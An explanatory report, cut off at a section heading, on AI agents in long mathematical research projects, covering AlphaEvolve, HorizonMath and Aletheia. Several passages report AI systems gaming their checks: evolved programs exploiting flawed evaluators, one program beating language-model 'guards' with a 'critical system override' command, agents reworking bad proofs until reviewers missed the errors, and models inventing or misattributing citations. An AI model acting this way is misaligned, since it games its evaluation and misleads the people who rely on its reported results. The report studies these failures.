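# AI agents on long mathematical research projects

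## What a long mathematical project requires

A long mathematical research project is an attempt, over weeks, months or years, to settle a question that nobody can yet answer. Until recently only people took on such projects. In 2025 and 2026 several groups began to hand large parts of them to AI systems built on language models, which are programs that respond to text by producing more text, including computer code and mathematical argument. Some systems worked for a few hours and others for more than a month. The people in charge also intervened much more in some projects than in others, so a headline rarely shows how much of the research the AI did.

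Most tests of mathematical ability, for people and AI alike, use set problems. Somebody has already solved a set problem, its wording doesn't change, and whoever attempts it knows that a solution of manageable length exists. Research problems come with none of these guarantees. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a Google DeepMind system that assists mathematicians with open-ended work. The changes they made before an outside group tested it on a benchmark of very hard set problems illustrate the difference. They removed the opening conversation in which the system and its user work out the question, fixed a single goal, "solve the problem", and added a 48-hour time limit.

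In ordinary use, the question changes during the project. When the mathematician Gergely Bérczi brought the system a conjecture about a family of coefficients, a few minutes of computation showed that the conjecture was false in the two smallest cases and that the planned proof would not work. The system corrected the conjecture and then looked for a new proof.

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

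Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that much of a long project can consist of failed attempts, and that a failed attempt can turn out to be useful much later. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that any solution would give rise to an elliptic curve (a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) that could not be "modular", meaning it could not correspond to a function from a particular, highly symmetrical family. Proving that all curves of the relevant class are modular would therefore prove the theorem, and Wiles began trying to do this late that summer.

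Wiles's *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995) includes a history of his work on the proof. By 1991 he had reduced the problem to bounding the size of an algebraic object, but the methods he knew best, those of Iwasawa theory, were not quite sufficient. That August he learned of a new construction by Matthias Flach, thought it more promising and put his own approach aside. In June 1993 he announced a proof in three lectures in Cambridge. His colleague Nick Katz then spent two months checking the manuscript line by line. In the NOVA television documentary *The Proof* (1997), both men describe how one of Katz's many questions exposed a fundamental error in the part that extended Flach's method.

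Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor tried for months to repair the gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, without success. In September 1994 Wiles returned to the broken argument one last time, mainly to understand why it failed, and on the 19th he saw how to complete the approach he had dropped three years earlier. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R.Taylor and A.Wiles*, points out that the final proof avoids the gap rather than closing it.

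Wiles got the ideas for that last step at different times. The basic idea came from the approach he had abandoned. In autumn 1992, while working on the method that later failed, he had noticed that a special class of prime numbers was important. The third piece was a result that the mathematician de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. Someone grading the project in 1992 would probably have marked the old approach as a dead end and the special primes as a detail.

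In Raussen's *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (2016), Wiles compares a mathematician to a squirrel that runs up one tree after another looking for nuts, and calls ruling out the wrong trees "really crucial". But the approach that worked for him in September 1994 used Iwasawa theory, which he had tried earlier and abandoned. A useful record of failures has to give the reason for each one, because the reason may stop applying, and a note that he had abandoned the Iwasawa approach would have been little help without it.

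### Agents, sessions and notes

Wiles kept most of this in his head. An AI system has to keep it some other way, as a small invented project can show. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the system tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares. The puzzle is old and its answer is known, but suppose the system has never seen it.

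Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. Given the chessboard, an agent might write a program that tries out placements, run it, see that the best attempt leaves two squares bare, change the program and run it again. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the program, gives the model the output and calls the model again. A harness also stores files, starts further agents (subagents) for parts of the work, and can enforce rules. In Zheng and colleagues' system, for example, a coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a separate reviewing agent accepts the code.

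Everything a model takes into account at one time must fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists several models with windows of a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate. Weeks of attempted proofs, programs and results can produce many times that much text. Anthropic also reports that models recall the contents of the window less accurately as the text grows. This is partly because a model relates every token to every other, so ten times as much text means a hundred times as many pairs.

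Long runs therefore proceed in sessions, bounded stretches of work that each start with a fresh window. The news site VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's description of the difficulty: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". On Tuesday, the agent has only the notes it wrote on Monday. If its notes on the chessboard read "best result so far: 60 squares covered", it will probably try for 62. If they add that the two bare squares were white in all forty attempts, it has a clue that covering all 62 may be impossible.

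Many harnesses record everything, but the next session cannot read it all without filling its context window, as the last session did, so someone or something has to choose what it reads. One common method is compaction, in which the model summarises a nearly full window and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later", as was the case with Wiles's special primes in 1992. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, in which the complete log stays outside the window and the model can fetch any part of it on request. Nothing is then lost permanently, but the model will look something up only if the session's notes give it a reason to.

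Small losses also add up. If a fact has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rewriting of the notes, and nobody goes back to the log, its chance of surviving a hundred rewritings is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

### Checking the work

An evaluator is a program that scores a candidate solution automatically. For the chessboard, it would count the covered squares. Evaluators are fast, use little compute, and give scores that are hard to dispute. A system that has one can try millions of candidates without understanding why some do better. But the chessboard evaluator will return 60 for the best attempt every time, which doesn't show that 62 is impossible. It also can't score an explanation. Many research questions require a proof, which has no obvious numerical score.

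Systems check proofs in ordinary mathematical language with a verifier, which is another model or a separate call to the same model that looks for errors. Suppose the agent claims that dominoes can cover any part of a chessboard that has as many black squares as white. A good verifier would give a counterexample. Removing both neighbours of a white corner square and two other white squares keeps the counts equal, but no domino can then cover the corner.

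Verifiers catch some errors in proofs, but not all. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave Zheng and colleagues' system an open question in group theory, a reviewing agent found a flaw in the system's proof. Lackenby read the proof and the criticism, saw how to fill the gap, and settled the question. But Zheng and colleagues also found that an agent under pressure to satisfy its reviewers sometimes reworked a bad argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the error.

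Lean removes that risk. It is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is missing. Rewriting mathematics in such a language, called formalisation, is laborious. Even the chessboard puzzle would have to begin with definitions of a square, adjacency, a domino and a covering. A person still has to read the definitions, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone removed the wrong two corners in the definition of the board, Lean would accept a valid proof about the wrong board.

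### The research cycle

A long project requires deciding what to work on next, as well as checking whether the work is right. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) directed an AI system for several weeks in research on the Grothendieck constant, which measures how far a standard shortcut for hard optimisation problems can overshoot. They then proposed a simple model of the whole research process in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*. In their model, a project always has a research state, which is a compact summary of its history used to choose the next step. The state covers current goals, proved and conjectured claims, the evidence for them, failed approaches, open gaps and choices not yet made. Research judgement uses the state to select an action, such as proving a lemma (an auxiliary result), looking for a counterexample, comparing several failures or restating the goal. Technical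 execution carries out the action, and the results update the state before the cycle repeats.

In the chessboard example, the state after Monday contains the goal (cover 62 squares), forty failures, the remark about white squares, and a technical detail about one of the search programs. That program followed a closed loop that visits all 64 squares once, stepping each time to an adjacent square.

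The next judgement is whether to speed up the search or ask why the failures look alike, and the agent chooses to ask why. Execution is then a short proof. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes need 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing two black ones leaves 30 black squares and 32 white, and no covering exists. The original goal is now gone, so the update must replace it as well as record the theorem. A natural next question is what happens when the two missing squares have different colours. A quick computer check on a four-by-four board finds a covering in every case, and the state should record the claim that a covering always exists as tested on one small board and unproved in general.

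On the second turn, good judgement means looking for a proof instead of doing more testing, and the old loop becomes useful. Its squares alternate in colour, so removing one black and one white square cuts the loop into two stretches with an even number of squares each (or leaves one even stretch, if the two were neighbours on the loop). Dominoes laid end to end along the stretches then cover every remaining square. The loop, which is the key to the second theorem, was a by-product of a search that could never have succeeded, so notes that kept only results would have left it out.

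Li and colleagues treat judgement, execution and the upkeep of the state as separate functions, so a system may perform one well and another badly. They call the cycle simplified and acknowledge older sources for it, including George Pólya's separation of planning from carrying out a plan and Alan Schoenfeld's studies of how people monitor their own problem-solving. In practice the boundaries blur. Wiles made the decisive switch to his special primes "almost unconsciously" while presenting a lecture on something else, and it is hard to say whether that was judgement or execution. The model is still useful for asking which function failed when a run stalls.

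### Time, parallel work and dependent steps

Accounts of long runs tend to begin with elapsed time, which includes hours the system spends waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply. Elapsed time is easily confused with the amount of parallel computation and the number of dependent steps. Parallel computation is work done at the same time. A thousand copies of the chessboard search running for an hour use a thousand hours of computing, but no copy builds on another's results. The number of dependent steps is the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. The second chessboard theorem came at the end of a short chain of this kind, in which the failures suggested the colour argument and the colour argument suggested the new question.

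Extra computers speed up only the work that can run in parallel. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, one agent reviews the literature while another designs a computational method, but the large search that uses the method cannot begin until the method is ready.

The run by Li and colleagues shows how much these figures can differ. It lasted 39 calendar days, and the main phase took the first 19. It used roughly 240 sessions with at most five running at a time, so there were at least about 48 successive rounds. These totals don't show how many of those rounds depended on the one before. The number of dependent steps is usually the hardest of the three figures to obtain, and it is probably the most relevant to whether a system can do research, since every dependent step relies on the notes being right.

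In this report, a run is coherent if its later work fits what it has already established. This means that it pursues the current goal, treats a tested claim as tested and a proved one as proved, and does not repeat a failed approach without a new reason. Progress is a change in the research state that brings the goal closer or gives good grounds for changing it. A theorem can count as progress, and so can a failure with a known cause. Hours, pages and the number of lemmas do not count by themselves. Li and colleagues found that their system had been recording proofs of restricted cases as progress on a general claim that remained as open as before. A run can also be coherent and make almost no progress, as with forty carefully recorded searches of the chessboard that never consider the white squares.

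## Evolutionary search, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

Evolutionary search is one way to keep a long run going. The harness stores only the best candidate programs and their scores, a language model writes altered versions of them, and the harness adds any improvements to the store. Each call to the model starts afresh from a few stored programs, so a search can continue for days without filling a context window.

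### The loop

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the method with a question about graphs, which consist of points and of edges that each join two points. How many edges can a graph on 50 points have if it contains no triangle and no closed loop of four edges? An ordinary local search would start from a random graph and add or remove one edge at a time. It would score each graph by its number of edges, minus a penalty for every triangle or four-edge loop, and keep the changes that raised the score. Evolutionary search instead alters a program that generates a graph:

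1. The harness keeps a store of programs and their scores. At first it holds only one or a few simple programs.
2. The harness puts some of the better programs into a prompt, together with a description of the problem and any advice from the user, and a language model writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the graph it produces.
4. If the score is good enough, the program joins the store, and the cycle repeats.

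A harness that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill its store with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two standard remedies. One is to divide the store into "islands", populations that evolve mostly separately, so that an early success on one island can't crowd out everything else. The other, called MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group, so that an unusual program with a mediocre score can survive long enough to lead to better ones.

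Altering a program with a language model takes far more computation than adding an edge to a graph, but it can be worthwhile because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best answer to the 50-point question, has 175 edges, but a short program can generate it. The countless unstructured graphs on which a local search gets stuck often have no short program, so a search among programs may never encounter them.

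### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced the method in December 2023 with FunSearch. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired a language model with an evaluator because such models often produce plausible but false statements. The evaluator discards outputs that score badly, so the model can be wrong most of the time. Google DeepMind (2023) said this was the first time anyone had used large language models to make discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences.

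FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, each with n coordinates equal to 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In two dimensions there are 9 points and 12 lines, and the largest cap set has 4 points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, and the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. People had written most of the program, which went through the points one at a time and added each one that didn't complete a line. The language model rewrote only the function that set the order in which the points were tried.

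AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, loosened most of FunSearch's restrictions. FunSearch altered a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve alters whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small model and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. FunSearch's evaluator had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve's evaluations can run for hours on many machines. In an early result, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, beating the previous record of 592. A person still supplies the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator.

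### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems to find out how widely it is useful. The problems came from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and some were already solved while others were open. Most ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, and the team reported every problem, including those they had tried only briefly.

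Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team needed a day or two, though they were not experts in many of the areas.

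The 36 matches are hard to interpret because in some cases no better result is possible. For several classical inequalities, mathematicians know which function gives the best constant, and the model proposed the right kind of function within a round or two, apparently because it recognised the formula. On an 80-year-old question about hypergraphs (graphs whose edges join three points), the system typically reached 5/9, the value mathematicians believe is the best, in a single step and never improved on it.

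On one of the easier problems, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost between a fifteenth and a thirtieth as much per token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used weaker ones, and the team suspect that the weaker models' odd suggestions added useful variety.

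For most problems the team used what they call search mode, in which the stored programs are themselves search programs. Each receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, and the evaluator scores the best object it returns. If each program instead produced one graph or one set of numbers, a slow and costly call to a language model would yield a single candidate in the time a conventional search can test millions. Programs that search broadly tend to score best early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. The final construction may therefore depend on a long chain of steps, each of which passes on only an object, without an argument.

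In generalizer mode, a program must produce a construction for every size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. The model has to infer the pattern from its own solutions for small n. The team got better general rules when they showed it fewer examples. Their most complete success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional space over a finite field (a number system with finitely many numbers). AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and two other Google systems handled the proof: Deep Think proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof rewrote the proof in Lean. The gain was small, since the formula's two main terms matched the previous record. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the team checked it by hand.

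### Sums and differences

One of the 67 problems has a score simple enough to work out on paper. Take the set {0, 1, 3}. Adding two of its members, or doubling one, gives six different sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6). Subtracting one member from another, or from itself, gives seven differences (every whole number from −3 to 3). Differences usually outnumber sums because order matters in subtraction, and mathematicians want to know by how much they can do so. They measure this with an exponent C, the largest power for which there are arbitrarily large sets A and B such that the set of sums A + B is at most a constant times the size of A, while the set of differences A − B is at least about the size of A raised to the power C.

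An inequality from earlier work turns any finite set of non-negative whole numbers that includes 0 into a lower bound on C. If the set has S sums, D differences and largest member m, then

C ≥ 1 + log(D/S) / log(2m + 1).

For {0, 1, 3} this gives 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. The team told AlphaEvolve to maximize the right-hand side.

| Set | Who or what found it | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|---|
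| {0, 1, 3, 6, 13, 17, 21} | conventional computer search | 1.1078 |
| a much larger set | mathematicians, by special constructions | 1.1447 |
| 2,003 numbers | AlphaEvolve | 1.1479 |
| 54,265 numbers | AlphaEvolve, after a longer run | 1.1584 |
| later constructions | mathematicians, after AlphaEvolve's announcement | 1.1731 |

AlphaEvolve beat a record that mathematicians had reached through several rounds of special constructions, and it improved again when the team let it run longer. Mathematicians then surpassed its result with methods closer to the older constructions. The formula used to score each set cannot exceed 1.25, while the best known upper bound on C is 4/3. If C is greater than 1.25, even a perfect search would have stopped at 1.25, and going further would have required a better formula.

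### Plateaus

When a score stops rising, the search may have reached the true optimum, or it may only need more time or a better idea. In another of the 67 problems, the score measures how closely a function's autoconvolution (the function combined with itself in a certain way) can resemble a flat block, and it cannot exceed 1. The previous record was 0.88922. A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962, and the team moved on. Christopher Boyer and Zane Kun Li then independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods, which repeatedly move in the direction of steepest improvement. After seeing this result, the team ran their experiment for longer. AlphaEvolve's programs also began to use gradient methods after a few hours, and the score reached 0.961 after several more.

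Advice can also help when a search stalls. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total stays between −2 and 2, whether you add every term, every second term, every third term and so on. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 before progress slowed. When the team advised it to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time. Mathematicians know from earlier work that the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, but the run alone would not have shown how far short 380 falls.

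The team also looked for infinite cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. With seven cylinders, the error fell to around 10⁻²³ in two hours, small enough to start a rigorous proof from. With eight, it never fell below 0.003. Georgiev and colleagues read this as a hint that seven is the maximum, and a count of equations and unknowns also suggests this. As with the chessboard, the search cannot prove it. A numerical search for an upper bound on the Grothendieck constant later stalled as well.

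The cylinder search worked partly because the team chose the score well. They used distances, so the evaluator rewarded every small improvement. Counting the pairs of cylinders that touch would have scored a near miss no higher than an arrangement that was far off. Many questions have no natural score that rewards gradual progress. Erdős and Gyárfás asked whether a graph in which every point has at least three edges must contain a closed loop whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. The team penalised each such loop and searched graphs of up to 40 points for one with no penalty, but found none. A graph with one such loop need not be any closer to a counterexample than a graph with ten, and if no counterexample exists, the scores don't explain why.

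Evolutionary search can't prove that a construction is the best possible. One problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. AlphaEvolve found best-possible tilings for grids whose side is a perfect square, as 2025 is, but the harder half of the problem is to prove that fewer tiles won't work.

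### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

An evolutionary search will use any flaw in the evaluator that raises the score. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated certain integrals numerically. The search always eventually found wildly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores because the estimates were badly wrong.

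A subtler case concerned the smallest proportion of all possible triangles that a graph can have, given its proportion of all possible edges. The answers for all edge proportions form a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gives one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But the true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two of the points can pass below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. The team noticed because it scored better than the true curve, which Alexander Razborov had established years before. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, and the search then converged to the right answer.

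The impossible scores revealed both flaws. A flaw that raised the score on an open problem by a plausible one per cent would be much harder to spot. For some problems the team therefore used a slower evaluator with exact arithmetic, or checked the final constructions again at higher precision.

Evaluators that contain language models are even easier to exploit. The team invented a puzzle in which a program asks three guards two yes-or-no questions, knowing that some guards may lie, and then opens one of three doors to win up to $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won the top prize every time, but the average winnings were only $83 because the cheap language models playing the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Later programs used simpler wording. Eventually one program won $110 every time without solving the puzzle, by announcing a "critical system override" and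 ordering the guard to tell the truth.

### What a run leaves behind

A finished run leaves a store of scored programs and the best objects they found. In the terms of Li and colleagues' model, this is a very limited research state. It contains one goal, which the run can't change, and the evidence so far, but no lemmas and no list of failed approaches with the reasons for them. Even if a thousand variants fail for the same reason, the harness drops them all without recording that reason, so the model can propose another variant with the same flaw.

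Comments in programs are a partial exception. In the guards puzzle, comments correctly identified the guards' poor comprehension as the main obstacle, and later versions addressed it. But a comment reaches later prompts only if its program scores well enough to stay in the store. An explanation of why something failed will usually be in a program with a bad score, so it is unlikely to reach them.

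People supplied the missing parts of the state between runs. For example, one problem compares the roots of a polynomial with its critical points when the roots sum to zero. The team thought they knew exactly which inequalities in a family were true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that violated the others. It found no counterexamples to some of the inequalities they expected to be false. When the team examined its best polynomials, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of the condition on the roots. They then conjectured two new inequalities, both of which the mathematician Tang later proved.

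Work on the Kakeya needle problem shows how much of the direction can come from people. The task is to arrange n thin triangles with different slopes so that they overlap as much as possible and cover the least area. In search mode, without any hints, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by Uri Keich within one or two hours. But the team also wanted a readable rule that works for every n:

- The first programs spaced the triangles almost evenly and did worse than Keich's construction when n was large.
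- The team told the system to avoid even spacing. It tried geometric progressions, which also did worse.
- The team suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. The new programs extended it to every n but did badly just above each power of two.
- The team looked at pictures of the arrangements, saw that one triangle lay far from the rest, and asked for a fix. The next programs did better.

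Each of these instructions contained a conclusion about why a family of programs had failed, and the people had to draw it themselves.

Even a small hint could matter. For one problem in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve's constructions were far from the best known size until the team told it what size was possible. It then came close immediately and eventually matched that size. In another problem, the largest known set of points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle had 110 points. The researchers who found it suspected that 112 was possible and had searched for months. Given three pieces of advice about the likely symmetry and position of the points, AlphaEvolve found a 112-point set in a few days. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

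The few hours of preparation per problem therefore leave out a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent "many months" discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They could often formulate the goal well only after seeing the results of a poor formulation.

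### Successors and the HorizonMath benchmark

Later systems have made the search cheaper and more effective. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that also uses islands and can run on models that anyone can download. It matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. With the same budget, it outperforms two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of the nine.

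*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains its model during the search, using the scores as rewards. AlphaEvolve's model stays the same throughout the search. Ordinary training of this kind aims for a good average, but a discovery needs only one exceptional result, so TTT-Discover uses a training objective that favours the best attempts. It also replaces the usual evolutionary selection with a simpler rule for choosing which earlier solutions to build on. With the same model and the same amount of computing, it gets significantly better results than ThetaEvolve, a similar system that keeps the evolutionary rules. The model can learn something from failures during a run, but what it learns is stored in its numerical weights, where nobody can read it as a reason or check whether it still applies.

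Stronger models have also reduced the need for an evolutionary loop. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems whose answers a program can check. Ten have known solutions, and the other 103 are open. Some ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, some for a construction that beats the record, and some for an object that nobody has found. Models generally get one attempt at each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Max, the best of nine entries on the revised benchmark, solved seven problems with known solutions and six open ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had already solved three of those six.

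One of the six is the needle problem with 128 triangles. Keich's construction covers an area of 0.11921, and AlphaEvolve had reduced this to 0.11481. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.10915, almost 5 per cent less. Its answer was a search program much like those that AlphaEvolve evolves. The program started from several promising patterns and moved whole blocks of triangles, then smaller blocks, and finally single triangles. The model wrote it without a store of earlier scored programs to build on, although it got a second attempt after its first success. AlphaEvolve could probably have done better, since Georgiev and colleagues had expected longer runs and more guidance to improve their areas. Still, a single answer from a 2026 model can do some of the work that needed a whole evolutionary run in 2025.

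Some candidates still pass the evaluator without solving the problem. If a problem requires an exact formula, a program can calculate the number to 20 digits by brute force and pass the numerical check without finding a formula. Wang and colleagues reveal at most five significant figures of each number, so that models are less likely to fit a formula to the digits, and use another language model to screen the answers for forbidden methods. Of the answers that passed the numerical check, the screening model rejected 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol in its coding harness, Codex, and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Each total is several times the number of problems the best model actually solved. The screening model can also make mistakes, so specialists checked the six new solutions.

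Without a proof, even a genuine formula that agrees with the computed value to 20 digits is only a very strong conjecture. HorizonMath, like every system that depends on an automatic score, leaves out problems whose answer is a proof. For those problems, researchers turned to agents that write proofs in ordinary language and verifiers that check the proofs for errors.

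## Agents that write, check and revise proofs, late 2025 to mid-2026

From late 2025, several groups built agents around a loop in which one call to a language model writes a proof, another looks for errors, and a third repairs them. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's Aletheia. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and first results.

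### How Aletheia works

Aletheia has three subagents, all built on Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that pursues several lines of reasoning at once. The Generator writes a solution in ordinary mathematical language, and the Verifier checks it for errors. The Reviser reworks a solution that fails the check, and the Verifier then checks the new version. The loop stops when the Verifier approves a solution. If it approves none within a preset number of attempts, Aletheia reports that it found no solution.

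A reasoning model writes a long stretch of working before it answers. The Verifier reads the finished solution without that working, and Feng and colleagues found that the same model then notices flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it doesn't know the answer. The working may also make a false claim look well supported. After pages of argument that dominoes can cover any board with equal numbers of black and white squares, a model may accept the claim, whereas a fresh reader might think of the isolated corner.

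The team tested the effect of extra computation by running Deep Think alone on 30 problems of Olympiad difficulty, once per problem at each level of computation. Its score rose substantially as they increased the computation by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. By January 2026, a newer version needed about a hundredth of the computation for the same score. With a very large amount, it could also solve the 2025 Olympiad's tiling problem, whose harder half AlphaEvolve could not solve. Extra computation brought similar gains on PhD-level exercises, but accuracy was much lower throughout, and the team concluded that computation alone would not be enough for research.

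With the same underlying model, the full loop did better than Deep Think alone at every level of computation tested. Aletheia scored 93 per cent on the Olympiad set. It offered solutions to fewer than 60 per cent of the PhD exercises, and more than 82 per cent of those solutions were correct, so it solved roughly half of the set. Not offering a solution to every problem is useful because experts have little time to check proofs, and a wrong one can take days to refute.

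Aletheia can also search the web. Without search, the underlying model often invented papers to support its claims. After it was trained to use search, it rarely invented papers, but it still attributed results to real papers that don't contain them. Those errors are harder to catch because a reader has to open the paper to check.

### Seven hundred open Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes, which is unusual for such work.

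| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted | 700 |
| Aletheia proposed a solution | 212 |
| Mathematicians could judge the solution right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| New, after later corrections | 4 |

The largest group of errors is 137 solutions with fundamental flaws. The Verifier had passed all of them, so more than two-thirds of the solutions that people could judge were wrong even after a model had checked them.

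Another 50 solutions were valid but answered the wrong question, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition. In problem 75, Aletheia solved a fairly difficult question, and outside experts then pointed out that Erdős's wording didn't express what he meant. More often a technical term had two accepted meanings, and nobody had specified for Aletheia which one Bloom's site uses. Aletheia also tends to choose whichever reading makes a question easiest, even when an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. A Lean check would not have caught these 50, because their proofs were sound.

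Nine of the 13 solutions to the intended questions were already known. In five cases, Aletheia found and cited the published solution. In the other four, it produced a solution that people later found in the literature, and the team could not rule out that the model had learned the argument during training. One of the four, problem 397, is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Searching the literature took the mathematicians longer than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new results. They published five, then found that one of those, problem 935, was also known.

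The four remaining results are modest. Two answer only part of a problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. The most interesting, on problem 1051, shows that if a sequence of whole numbers grows fast enough, a certain infinite sum built from it is irrational. Mathematicians generalised this result with help from Aletheia and Deep Think, and the resulting paper became a test case for *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that formalises research papers. Feng and colleagues think that the four problems stayed open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have settled any of them.

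The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up and some of the 700 problems were never open. Four out of 700, or about 0.6 per cent, excludes the looked-up solutions but still counts the problems that were never open. That rate also applies to a November 2025 model, which its developers consider much weaker than the one they had two months later.

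The team later gave the 13 problems to Deep Think without the loop, and it solved eight, including problem 1051, with about twice the computation per problem. The comparison favours Aletheia, because the team chose the problems from Aletheia's successes, and Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

### A paper without human intervention

Aletheia's most advanced independent result concerns eigenweights, constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them but had no general method. They added one family, whose answer they already knew, to an internal test for Google's models. An earlier model eventually solved it, and they liked its proof enough to use it in their paper instead of their own.

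Feng then asked Aletheia for the eigenweights in general. He asked first about one family of symmetry groups, type A, and received a complete and correct answer. When he asked about type C and then type D, Aletheia adapted the same method to each. The method came from algebraic combinatorics and was unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. Deep Think, used on its own, failed on all three questions. Feng wrote the final paper himself, on the principle that only a person can be accountable for it.

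Feng and colleagues propose grading such work on two scales, autonomy and significance. For autonomy, H means that people did the core mathematics, C that people and AI both made essential contributions, and A that the AI produced all the core mathematics. The significance grades are 0 (an exercise), 1 (a minor new result), 2 (a publishable paper), 3 (a major advance) and 4 (a landmark such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem). They grade the eigenweights paper A2, problem 1051 A1, and the other new Erdős results A0, and give no result a 3 or a 4.

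For a paper graded C2, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo asked Aletheia about a difficult inequality for networks. Aletheia supplied an outline with the main ideas and they worked out the proofs, which reversed the usual division of labour.

The autonomy scale measures who supplied the mathematics, but not who chose the questions. For the eigenweights, a person knew the general problem was worth solving, had seen a model succeed on a special case, and decided to go from type A to C to D. In the terms of Li and colleagues' research cycle, Aletheia handled the execution and Feng handled most of the judgement. The result was also one of a few successes in a wider trial, where the models made no progress on their own on most of the research problems.

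### First Proof, first round

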